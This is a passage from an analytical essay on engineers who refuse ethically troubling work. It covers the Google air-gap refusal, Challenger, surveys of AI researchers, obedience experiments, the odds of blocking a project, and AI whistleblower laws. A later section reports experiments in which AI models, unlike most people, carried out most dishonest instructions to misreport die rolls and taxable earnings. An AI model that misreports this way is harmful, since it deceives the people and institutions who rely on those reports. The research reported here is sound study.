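American and German law differ less in results than in theory, partly because Title VII protects some refusals that *Pierce* does not. Ortho offered Pierce other projects at the same salary, which is close to what a German court would have required, though the court might also have asked whether the demotion she described was necessary. The tram driver would have had no claim under *Pierce*, since no public rule forbids army advertisements on trams. He might well have won under Title VII, where he could have argued that he held his pacifism as strongly as others hold a religion,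 and his employer would have had to explain why changing trams once in 21 months was a substantial burden.

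## How employers have treated engineers and scientists who refused

When no law settles the matter, the employer decides what happens to an engineer who refuses a task. It can give the task to someone else, drop or shrink it, punish her, or combine these responses. Ortho took Grace Pierce off the drug at the same salary, and she believed it was also demoting her. Only a handful of other cases are well documented, and most involve protests, complaints or testimony as well as a refusal, so it is often hard to tell what the employer was reacting to.

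### Offering a transfer

Microsoft published its statement on military work in October 2018, the day after Brad Smith and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, discussed the subject at a monthly staff meeting. The statement acknowledged that some employees work in other countries, or are citizens of them, and may not want to work on certain projects. Microsoft offered to help them look for another team, which Smith called "talent mobility". He introduced this offer with "as is always the case", so he was describing an existing practice rather than a new right.

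Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) made the policy sound more generous than Smith's own wording did. It reported him as saying that the company would work with employees who opposed military projects to transfer them. Suppose an engineer objects to building part of a military cloud service. On Axios' account, the company would find her a place on another team. Under Smith's wording, she has to find one herself, and her manager has no guidance on what to do about the assignment while she looks. If no other team wants her, she still has the assignment. Even if she does transfer, she loses more than she would by refusing the one task, because she gives up her team and all the work there that she didn't object to.

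This is an easy way for a company as large as Microsoft to avoid conflict. Smith connected the offer to the company's size and range of products, and a firm with one team and one contract could not make the same offer.

Nobody seems to have said publicly that they used the offer to leave a military project. Perhaps few people wanted to, but an engineer who moved would have had little reason to announce it, and her move would look like any other in the company's records. Smith offered help to employees who wanted to move "for whatever reason", so she did not have to give one. This has an advantage over a tribunal, because objectors are not questioned about their beliefs, but it also means that the company may not know how many objectors it has.

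### Nine engineers at Google

In early 2018, nine software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an "air gap". Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) is based on accounts from four current and former employees, who asked for anonymity. An air gap physically separates a customer's computers from others on a network, so an intelligence agency can identify its own rack of machines and wipe it at any time. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military contracts, but the engineers were not convinced that their employer should help the government wage war.

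Google gave way, at least for a time. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the objections and announced that the company would postpone the feature, but another said that the engineers managed to reduce its scope. A company spokesperson declined to comment. Bloomberg does not report that Google punished any of the engineers.

The law probably did not require Google to respond as it did. The engineers objected on moral grounds to lawful work, and because they refused only one task, the National Labor Relations Board might have treated their action as an unprotected partial strike. Google could also have replaced them, since Bloomberg reports that the feature was not very difficult technically and that other engineers could easily have built it.

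Who the nine were probably mattered more. Bloomberg calls them influential, and sympathetic colleagues celebrated them as the "Group of Nine". Bloomberg's sources also credit them with helping to set off the larger protests over Project Maven, and punishing them would have given the protesters another grievance. Hölzle had also reportedly supported objectors before. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, several engineers threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped the government spy. A former executive who attended the meeting says Hölzle took the engineers' side.

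Google took a commercial risk by giving way to the engineers. Diane Greene had made government contracts central to her strategy for Google's cloud business. Google held the approval that almost 80% of federal cloud contracts required, but Amazon and Microsoft held a higher one for sensitive data. Without an air gap, Google was likely to struggle to compete for parts of JEDI, the Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion. In October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* said that Google could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. The engineers' refusal may have contributed to the certification problem. But Amazon and Microsoft had each had to set up a separate government cloud to qualify,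 and Google might not have managed that in a few months even if the nine engineers had agreed to do the work.

Google eventually sold this kind of product. By April 2024 it had an air-gapped version of its cloud that could run without connecting to the public web, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that US authorities had cleared it for Top Secret defense and intelligence work. A year later, Google's Leigh Palmer announced clearance for Secret military data as well in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level* (2025). By then the range included a portable version in a rugged case. These products may not descend from the feature that the nine declined to build. The nine seem to have avoided building that feature themselves, but if they wanted to keep isolated Google computers out of the military's hands, they gained about six years at most.

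In 2026, Google staff signed a protest letter asking the company to turn down classified AI work, which is different from refusing an assigned task. The Next Web reports that Sofia Liguori, who signed it, said the main response was to encourage staff to trust the leadership to sign good contracts. Managers can answer a petition with reassurance, but when an engineer refuses an assigned task, they have to decide what to do about it.

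### Allan McDonald and the launch form

Allan McDonald directed Morton Thiokol's booster rocket project and represented the company at the Kennedy Space Center for the Challenger launch. His job included signing a form to approve the launch. NPR's *Remembering Allan McDonald* describes how he refused the night before and kept arguing for a delay because freezing temperatures could compromise the booster joints, ice on the launchpad could damage the shuttle's heat tiles, and rough seas were forecast where ships would recover the boosters. He told NASA officials that if anything went wrong, he would not want to be the person explaining the launch to a board of inquiry.

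According to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch*, McDonald's refusal to sign the form forced Joe Kilminster, a company vice president, to sign it instead. NASA needed approval from Thiokol but not from McDonald himself, so he did not have the veto that Robert Lund had.

The evidence suggests that McDonald's testimony annoyed Thiokol more than his refusal to sign did, although people often remember him as an engineer whose employer punished him for refusing. In the weeks after the explosion, he was working full time in Huntsville, Alabama, where NASA managed the booster program. Twelve days after the accident, he was sitting at the back of a closed hearing when a NASA official told the presidential commission that Thiokol had some concerns but had approved the launch. McDonald raised his hand and said that the company had recommended, in writing,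 not launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit.

After McDonald testified, Thiokol stopped him from going back to Huntsville. At a May 2 hearing of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), he described what followed. Ed Dorsey, whom the company had brought out of retirement to run its space division, felt that McDonald would be better off working on problems in the plant. McDonald had developed one of the fixes that Thiokol proposed for the joint, but nobody asked him to the first formal meeting about it, and he had to borrow a colleague's copy of the presentation. He learned in a hallway that colleagues had produced failure analysis data without sending it to him. According to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, he also went from running the rocket motor project, with many people under him, to a new post as director of special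 projects, where he shared staff with others.

NPR calls this a demotion. McDonald told the commission that it was not exactly one: "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job" (Los Angeles Times, *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*). Ed Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace group, responded that the company had changed many people's duties and had not demoted anyone. He also told two senators that the company had not meant to punish anyone and that NASA had nothing to do with the transfers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*.

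Garrison's account has some support, because Thiokol did reorganize the whole division. Of the four vice presidents who had overruled the engineers, one became Dorsey's deputy, and Lund and Jerald Mason lost their authority over the booster engineers. Only Kilminster, who had signed the form, kept the same responsibilities. But a reorganization does not explain why an engineer who had helped design a fix had to borrow the slides about it. The company's chairman, Charles Locke, weakened Garrison's account further when he told the Wall Street Journal that things would be different once the commission had finished, and that Thiokol did not pay people to "wander around the country gossiping with people."

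Roger Boisjoly had also argued against the launch, but unlike McDonald, he had no form to refuse to sign. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he recalls that company lawyers told witnesses to answer only yes or no and volunteer nothing. He, McDonald and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, ignored the advice. Thiokol then moved Boisjoly, too, away from NASA work. Only McDonald had refused a task, but both men had testified, so their testimony seems the likelier reason they were moved. This compares only two people, and the company may have resented everything they did, but it fits what Locke said.

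McDonald told the commission that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, came into his office, slammed the door and demanded to know why McDonald was giving the commission information without going through his own management. Mulloy remembered closing the door normally and shaking hands. He said he had wanted to know why McDonald had not told his managers, on the night before the launch, that he still objected to it.

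The commission's chairman, William Rogers, called the apparent punishment shocking and said the two engineers deserved promotion. More than 30 Democratic senators protested in a letter, and NASA's inspector general opened an investigation. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. Thiokol relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. The shuttle flew again in 1988, and McDonald stayed at the company until 2001. He told an interviewer he had expected to be "going out the door" and that the commission and certain members of Congress had saved his job, according to the Press Herald.

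Few engineers or scientists who refuse a task can expect this kind of help. Thiokol's contracts came from a government that was publicly investigating the accident, so politicians could threaten to take away work the company badly wanted to keep. Nobody could make a similar threat to a firm that sells pumps to several hundred private customers.

### Engineers who sue

Cases at less famous workplaces usually become public when an engineer sues, so outsiders hear the allegations long before any court rules on them. *Engineers Claim They Were Fired for Refusing to Sign off on Defense* (Reynolds, 2013) describes a suit against Alliant Techsystems, a defense contractor. Three more recent disputes appear in *Colo. Engineer Says Employer Misread Claims To Ax Suit* (Koo, 2026); Castanet's *New Gold denies allegations it bypassed engineering requirements before firing senior employee*, about a Canadian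 mine; and The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

| Who sued | What the engineer did | Reason given | What happened next, by the engineer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Donnelly and Paul Braatz, Alliant Techsystems | Refused to sign off on missiles | They would have had to lie about flaws that could endanger Navy pilots | The company fired both |
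| A former chief engineer in Colorado | Objected to a request about documents | It allegedly meant falsifying them | The company fired her |
| Sarah Anderson, New Gold | Questioned a change to the plan for managing underground caves | No engineer had confirmed that it was safe | The company accused her of "borderline insubordination", then cut her post |
| Devin Kim, xAI | Pressed for safety measures on the chatbot Grok | Risks including discrimination and weapons of mass destruction | His supervisor fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the leadership |

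Only Donnelly and Braatz clearly refused a task. The Colorado engineer's case is close to a refusal, because someone who objects to falsifying a document would ordinarily not falsify it. Anderson and Kim raised concerns about other people's decisions, so retaliation against them would show how an employer treats critics, not necessarily how it treats people who refuse tasks.

The Colorado employer has asked a federal court to dismiss the engineer's suit, and she argues that the employer applied the wrong legal standard to her claim. xAI and its parent, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment on Kim's case. New Gold stands by its letter to Anderson but says it eliminated five positions in a restructuring unrelated to her concerns.

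New Gold's explanation resembles Thiokol's, and outsiders can't easily check either one. Anderson had a heated argument about the mine plan on September 9, 2025, and lost her job about seven weeks later. The timing looks bad for the company, but businesses often restructure, and if one with 100 employees cut five posts at random, any one critic would have a 5% chance of losing hers. Companies don't choose posts at random, but a budget engineer's may be an obvious one to cut for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Anderson's best evidence is probably the letter's reference to insubordination. The word normally means disobeying an instruction, and the account of her claim doesn't mention any that she disobeyed. A manager who uses it for awkward questions has started to treat a complaint as a refusal.

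### The refusals that leave no record

The public knows about McDonald because the shuttle exploded. If it had landed safely, he would have been a project director who had opposed a successful launch. His managers could also have pointed to a letter he wrote in December 1985 suggesting that O-ring erosion in one of the booster joints be taken off NASA's list of open problems. He later explained that he only wanted to reduce paperwork, since a full-time task force was dealing with the seals. In a private dispute, the letter might have made his refusal look inconsistent.

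The hearings also revealed an objection that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. A Thiokol engineer named Ebeling, who had spent nearly 25 years on rocket motors, believed the company should stop shipping them until it fixed the seals. He had never put this in writing in those words, but Boisjoly remembered him saying it two or three times a week in meetings late in 1985. When a commissioner asked whether he felt betrayed as his colleagues came to accept damaged seals, Ebeling said he was sorry the commissioner had asked, and then said yes. He seems to have kept doing his job throughout, as most engineers with doubts probably do.

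Because some outcomes stay private, public cases can make punishment look more or less common than it is. Suppose 100 engineers refuse tasks, and managers reassign the work in 60 cases, drop it in 30 and punish the engineer in 10. People who lose their jobs are more likely to talk, so a reporter might hear about one reassignment, one dropped task and five punishments. Five of the seven public cases are then punishments, although only a tenth of the refusals ended that way. If four of the five punished engineers then accept settlements that require them to keep quiet, the public is left with one case of each kind, and readers might conclude that the three responses are equally common. Microsoft, Google and Thiokol supply about one case each, which doesn't show how often employers respond in each way.

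The way a case becomes public also affects which grounds for refusal appear in the public record. Both lawsuits that involve something like a refused task are about falsification, which most American courts would recognize as a reason to protect an employee. An at-will engineer who loses her job for refusing lawful weapons work usually has no such claim, so she is much less likely to appear in court records. Newspapers may report her refusal if she works for a company as famous as Google, but probably not if she works for a 40-person gyroscope maker. Fears of an accident tend to become news only if the accident happens, which leaves out engineers who were wrong and those whose managers listened.

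Even published refusals can be hard to count. Collective Action in Tech, a public database, lists the nine Google engineers' refusal under "Protest" and dates it June 21, 2018, the day of Bloomberg's article, though it happened months earlier. Someone using the database to count task refusals would have to read every entry or miss one of the clearest examples.

Employers' files could show how managers usually respond to refusals, but employers have little reason to make them public. A company that punished someone will want to avoid the publicity, and a company that quietly found other work for an objector may worry that more employees will ask for the same.

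## How many people refuse, and whether the work stops

Without employers' files, estimates of how many people refuse have to rely on surveys, in which people predict their own behavior, and on a few experiments. An engineer who only wants to avoid doing weapons work herself can ignore these estimates. If she wants the work to stop, she needs to know how many others would refuse and how easily her employer could replace them.

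### What researchers and developers say they would do

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers between September 16 and October 13, 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and kill targets without a human decision. Fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20%) or military logistics (6%).

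Opponents then said what they would do if their own organization took on the work. For autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid working on the project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The latter group made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about 74% of all respondents opposed the work and about 55% would have avoided working on it.

These answers are open to doubt. Respondents were more likely to work at universities than the people who ignored the email, and a professor risks little by saying she would resign if her university built autonomous weapons, because it probably won't. At worst, if nobody who ignored the email would have resigned or threatened to, the 31% would fall to about 5%. That is surely too pessimistic. The survey also asked about AI forecasts and immigration, so it probably didn't attract only people with strong views on weapons,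 and Zhang and colleagues found no worrying signs of bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents.

Google's staff provide a rough check. The known resignations over Project Maven in 2018 came to about 1 for every 350 people who signed the petition, but Google gave way, so anyone who had threatened to leave no longer had a reason to. Google did not give way in April 2026. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that more than 560 employees had by then signed the letter against classified military work, two-fifths of them from the company's AI division. SAN puts Google DeepMind's staff at roughly 6,000, so the division's 225 or so signatories were just under 4% of its staff. Most opponents of autonomous weapons in the 2019 survey had said they would sign a petition. About a third of the Google signatories kept their names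 off the letter.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google's staff, because the contract's clause on human oversight may have reassured some of them and others may never have seen the letter. A few went further than signing. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes an October report for which the BBC spoke to several tech workers, including people who had recently resigned from DeepMind.

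Software developers seem less willing to refuse than the conference authors said they were. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position.

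In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents and including staff of non-profits, contractors and companies outside the tech industry. The engineers named their own ethical concerns, which included military work and privacy. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because their own position was precarious or their organization's incentives conflicted with doing so. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, and that engineers need help building collective power to resolve them. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*, based on interviews with 40 developers, similarly found that developers' authority to intervene varied and that their self-image often did not match their experience at work.

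Some engineers and scientists don't even raise the problem. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (October 2026) reported on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Someone who won't voice a concern in front of colleagues seems unlikely to refuse a task openly, but might still speak to a manager in private.

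A company that needs a replacement may also find one among new graduates. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports a survey of 129 computer science students in Canada and the United States, who ranked what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01, although all the students attended schools that taught AI ethics. But a student who put ethics last because most of the jobs she was considering raised no ethical problem might still turn down a weapons maker.

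### What people do when someone asks them

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, compared people's predictions with their behavior. They recruited 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He said that he and an Italian colleague had kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear. He added that all six had panicked, some had hallucinated, and two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data.

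He now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and asked the participant to write a message persuading the friends she had named to take part. The message had to use at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and was not allowed to mention the harm. He added that a university committee was still deciding whether to approve the study and wanted to hear from students. He left her alone for three minutes to think, then took her to a room with a computer, the committee's forms and a mailbox, and left her there for seven minutes. She could stop at any time without penalty.

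Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and did nothing else, 21 refused without reporting him, and 14 reported him to the committee. Of those 14, nine had written the message and five had refused. In all, 26 students (17%) refused the task.

A separate group of 138 students read a description of the experiment and predicted what they would do. Only 3.6% thought they would obey, and the group expected only 18.8% of other students at their university to do so.

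Gender, religious affiliation and scores on six personality traits did not reliably predict which students would refuse, though with so few refusers Bocchiaro and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference. Obedient students gave reasons like "It was expected of me", while those who refused or reported tended to talk about their own responsibility. The committee may have made obeying easier, since a student could tell herself that it would stop a bad study. The judges who ruled against Grace Pierce relied on the FDA in much the same way.

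People were much readier to refuse in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the results of ten die rolls, with payment rising from one US cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. The most dishonest instructions were, in effect, to report a six every time. Another 975 people received the instructions and earned money for following them. In a second experiment, 869 people received instructions about declaring earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both experiments, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

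The gap between 17% refusing in Amsterdam and well over half in these experiments probably has several causes. The Amsterdam students faced an authority figure who had explained why he wanted the message, while the others had written instructions from a stranger on the internet and stood to lose only a small payment. Reporting a false number is also more plainly a lie than writing an enthusiastic message. An engineer's manager is more like the Amsterdam experimenter than the stranger, and he also influences her salary. But she may have weeks to think, a professional code to cite and colleagues to ask.

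The Amsterdam result gives a crude way to correct the surveys. About 96% of the students who made predictions thought they would refuse or report, but 23.5% of those tested did so, roughly a quarter as many. Of the AI researchers, 55% said they would decline to work on autonomous weapons, and the same correction would reduce that to about 13%. This assumes that two very different groups overestimate themselves equally, so it could be far off. But 10% seems a more sensible working figure than 55% for how many specialists would refuse a task that most of them dislike.

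### How many refusals it takes

Suppose a company has three specialists who could write the guidance software for a missile, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If any one of them could do the work alone, the work stops only if all three refuse, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the work needs all three, one refusal is enough to stop it, and the probability of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is about 270 times as high.

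| How the specialists decide | Task any one of them can do | Task that needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 10% refuse | Blocked 0.1% of the time | Blocked 27% of the time |
| Independently, 55% refuse | 17% | 91% |
| All together, 10% chance of refusing | 10% | 10% |

The second row uses the survey's figure instead of the corrected one. If AI researchers refused at the rate they predicted, a company could struggle to staff an autonomous weapons project even when it needed only one of the three.

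The sums also show how likely one engineer's refusal is to matter. When any of the three could do the task, her refusal stops it only if both colleagues refuse too, which happens 1% of the time. When all three are needed, her refusal alone stops the work 81% of the time, because that is how often both colleagues would have agreed (0.9²).

In practice colleagues influence each other, as the Lombardy hospitals where every gynecologist objected suggest. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where the three either all agree or all refuse. The chance of blocking the task that any of them can do rises from 0.1% to 10%, while the chance of blocking the task that needs all three falls because their refusals now overlap. Engineers who are easy to replace therefore have the most to gain from talking to each other before anyone answers the manager. An indispensable engineer would give up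 power she already has if she agreed to refuse only when the others did.

Refusals that block a task may only delay it, perhaps by two months if the company needs that long to hire another specialist. The delay could still matter, for example if it gives a regulator time to look at the project. But the replacement could be better at the work or keener on it, as in the case of George the chemist.

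### Maven after Google left

Project Maven shows the difference between stopping work at one company and stopping it altogether. According to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), the public learned of Google's involvement in March 2018, employees published their open letter in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and released its AI principles. In August, employees learned of another disputed project, a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote anonymously that organizing against one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole."

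The protesters succeeded partly because Google needed them. Belfield attributes their bargaining power to high demand for a limited supply of AI researchers. He quotes Demis Hassabis, who advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said that there were not enough of them to go around. It also helped that the work was easy to give up. *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (Stan, 2026) puts the contract at a few million dollars, which made no real difference to a company that depends on advertising revenue.

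Maven continued after Google pulled out. SAN reports that Palantir took it over shortly afterward, and according to Diane Greene it later expanded into targeting. Nobody seems to have measured how long the change of contractor delayed the program. The protest's clearest result was Google's pledge against weapons work, which lasted almost seven years. For most of that time, an engineer who wanted to avoid building weapons could work at Google without having to refuse anything.

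The Pentagon could replace Google because other companies wanted the work. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a thesis meant to help the Defense Department attract more of these firms. They generally saw the department as an attractive customer, though its contracting rules put many of them off.

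By 2026, a company risked more by refusing. Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and, according to Stan, signed deals with seven others, including Google, on the terms Anthropic had rejected. Even if each of the eight companies had had an even chance of refusing and had decided independently, all eight would have refused only once in 256 times. The decisions probably weren't independent, because a company that had just watched the government punish a competitor had a good reason to sign.

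Google's employees had less leverage than in 2018 for similar reasons. Stan estimates that the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions of dollars, so a company gives up much more by declining the work. Staff had also seen Google fire 28 people in 2024 after protests over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google did withdraw from a $100 million competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, at about the time it signed the classified agreement. But managers made that decision, and employees who opposed the larger deal failed to stop it.

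A boycott worked better in South Korea, where the refusers' collaboration was hard to replace. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced that they would not collaborate with any part of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) because they feared that one of its centers was developing autonomous weapons with Hanwha Systems, a large arms company. According to Belfield, KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. A university depends on the goodwill of researchers elsewhere, and it can't replace 50 of them by signing a contract with someone else. But KAIST may never have planned to build the weapons, in which case the boycott achieved less. Hanwha also remained free to look for another partner.

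### When an AI agent can do the work

All of these calculations assume that a manager whose engineers refuse has to find another person. Companies now give a lot of programming to AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A manager who gives a refused task to an agent doesn't need a willing engineer to write the code, but still needs someone to instruct the agent and check the result.

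The experiments by Köbis and colleagues are the best evidence on how an AI agent responds to an instruction that a person might refuse. The researchers gave the same kinds of dishonest instructions to people and to four AI models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The models carried out about 95% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll experiment and about 60% in the tax experiment, compared with 25% to 40% for people. The difference remained when models received the instructions meant for people and people received those meant for models.

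Suppose the missile company can replace any specialist who refuses with an agent, and that the agent either does all the work or declines all of it. For the task that needs all three specialists, the chance that refusals block it falls from 27% to about 11% if the agent complies 60% of the time, and to about 1.4% if it complies 95% of the time. A task that any one of the three could do was already almost impossible to block, so the agent makes little difference.

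The bigger change may be that projects need fewer people. Suppose a system needs all five of its engineers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. At least one refuses 41% of the time. If agents take over four-fifths of the work, one engineer can do the rest. If any of the five could be that engineer, the work stops only when all five refuse, which happens one time in 100,000. Stan thinks DeepMind's researchers may be losing leverage because, as models get better, fewer people may be needed to improve them.

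Agents can also make managers more willing to ask for unethical work. In two other experiments by Köbis and colleagues, involving about 1,400 people, 95% of participants reported their die rolls honestly when they did the reporting themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 75% chose honest ones. When they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy, because the machine would cheat without being explicitly told to. A manager who would be embarrassed to tell an engineer to skip a safety check might give an agent a Friday deadline and not ask how the agent met it. But the effect depended on the kind of instruction. When people wrote to the agent in ordinary language, they requested no more cheating than they did from a person in the die-roll game, and only slightly more in the tax game.

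When an AI agent accepts work that an engineer would have refused, the manager also loses a warning. An engineer who refuses to skip a check tells her manager that something is wrong, and he may change his mind. However, Köbis and colleagues point out that handing work to a machine may leave more evidence than handing it to a person.

The four models in these experiments are all older than the ones companies were using in 2026, and newer models may refuse more or less often. The tasks involved lying about small sums, so the experiments did not directly test work on weapons or dangerous reactors. Models can also decline tasks, and they were much more honest when the instructions ended by saying that they were not permitted to misreport under any circumstances. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect. But the person giving the instructions is best placed to add the prohibition,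 and a manager who has just heard an engineer refuse is unlikely to do so.

A developer could instead train its model to decline a kind of work for everyone. Every copy would then refuse together, the pattern in the last row of the table, which gives replaceable workers the most power. A company would be stuck unless it had access to another model it could try. Engineers whose approval a law or contract requires probably have the most secure power to stop a project, because an agent can write the design but can't sign it for them.

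## What the law gives an AI researcher who declines a task

An AI researcher who declines a task can use the general laws on dangerous or unlawful work, though legislators wrote them mostly with factories, railroads and trucks in mind. Since 2025 three American states have passed laws aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Two of these laws protect employees who report a problem, but none protects an employee for refusing a task alone.

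### Laws written for AI companies

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for "disclosing" information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague who can investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger".

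The terms "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" are both narrow. A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who builds products may not qualify. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage or loss. The incident must also involve an AI system helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

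If an employee who meets these tests shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation. SB 53 does not give these protections to an employee who refuses a task without reporting anything.

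New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, from Whistleblower Network News, described an earlier version. The New York State Legislature's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on employees, but it preserves rights under existing law, and New York's general labor law is unusually helpful to people who refuse tasks.

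Illinois's governor signed a similar law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly protected covered employees who disclose information, in nearly the same words as California's. The final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee for "disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation" of the new law. An engineer who warns her manager that she will go to the authorities would therefore be protected before she does so. The legislature did not change the separate section of the Whistleblower Act that protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity.

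Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered reports of infringements of the AI Act. It requires member states to protect people who report breaches they learned about through their work, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Workers do not need a safety job to qualify, but they must have reported something.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with senators from both parties. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, lists it and its House companion as pending. The bill would protect employees and contractors who give regulators, members of Congress or their own managers information about an "AI security vulnerability or AI violation." An AI violation could be a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to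 a substantial and specific danger.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the bill but note that it "stops short of protecting refusal to do unlawful acts." They propose protecting employees who refuse a directive they reasonably believe would require them to break federal law or a state law on AI. They also want to delete the phrase about failing to respond, because a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The bill would give employees who win their cases their jobs back and twice their lost pay, but Gitau and colleagues warn that the law on unvested shares is unsettled. For a researcher paid largely in shares, those could be worth more than her salary.

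### When a company breaks its own safety rules

California employees may also be able to defend a refusal by combining SB 53 with an older law. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" therefore violates a state statute, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

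The older law, *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), applies to employers generally. It bars them from punishing anyone for refusing to take part in something that "would result in a violation" of a state or federal statute. An engineer could argue that it protects her if she refuses a task that would make the company breach its framework. SB 53 supports this reading because it expressly leaves section 1102.5 intact and adds its own remedies to those in other laws.

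This is an inference from the two texts, not an established rule. It works best when the framework is precise. If a company promises in its framework to do 1,000 test runs before an agent gets access to outside systems, and it has done 200, the engineer can prove the breach by counting. If the company promises only "appropriate testing", she has to persuade a judge that 200 runs were too few.

For her refusal to be protected, she also has to be right about the violation. Section 1102.5 protects people who report a violation if they have "reasonable cause to believe" there is one, but the part on refusals covers an activity that "would result" in a violation and does not mention belief. Suppose she emails her manager that the release breaks the framework and refuses to work on it, and a judge later finds that the release complied. If her belief was reasonable, the company could not lawfully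 punish her for the email, but it could probably punish her for the refusal. California's legislators could fix this mismatch by using the same words in both places.

The company's lawyers could also argue that the framework deals with catastrophic risks, so a badly tested agent that merely books the wrong flights probably would not breach it. They could add that widening the agent's access on Monday violates nothing because the company will finish the tests before the release on Friday. That argument is weaker because the words "would result in" seem to cover preparatory work, but the engineer would need evidence that nobody had planned the extra tests.

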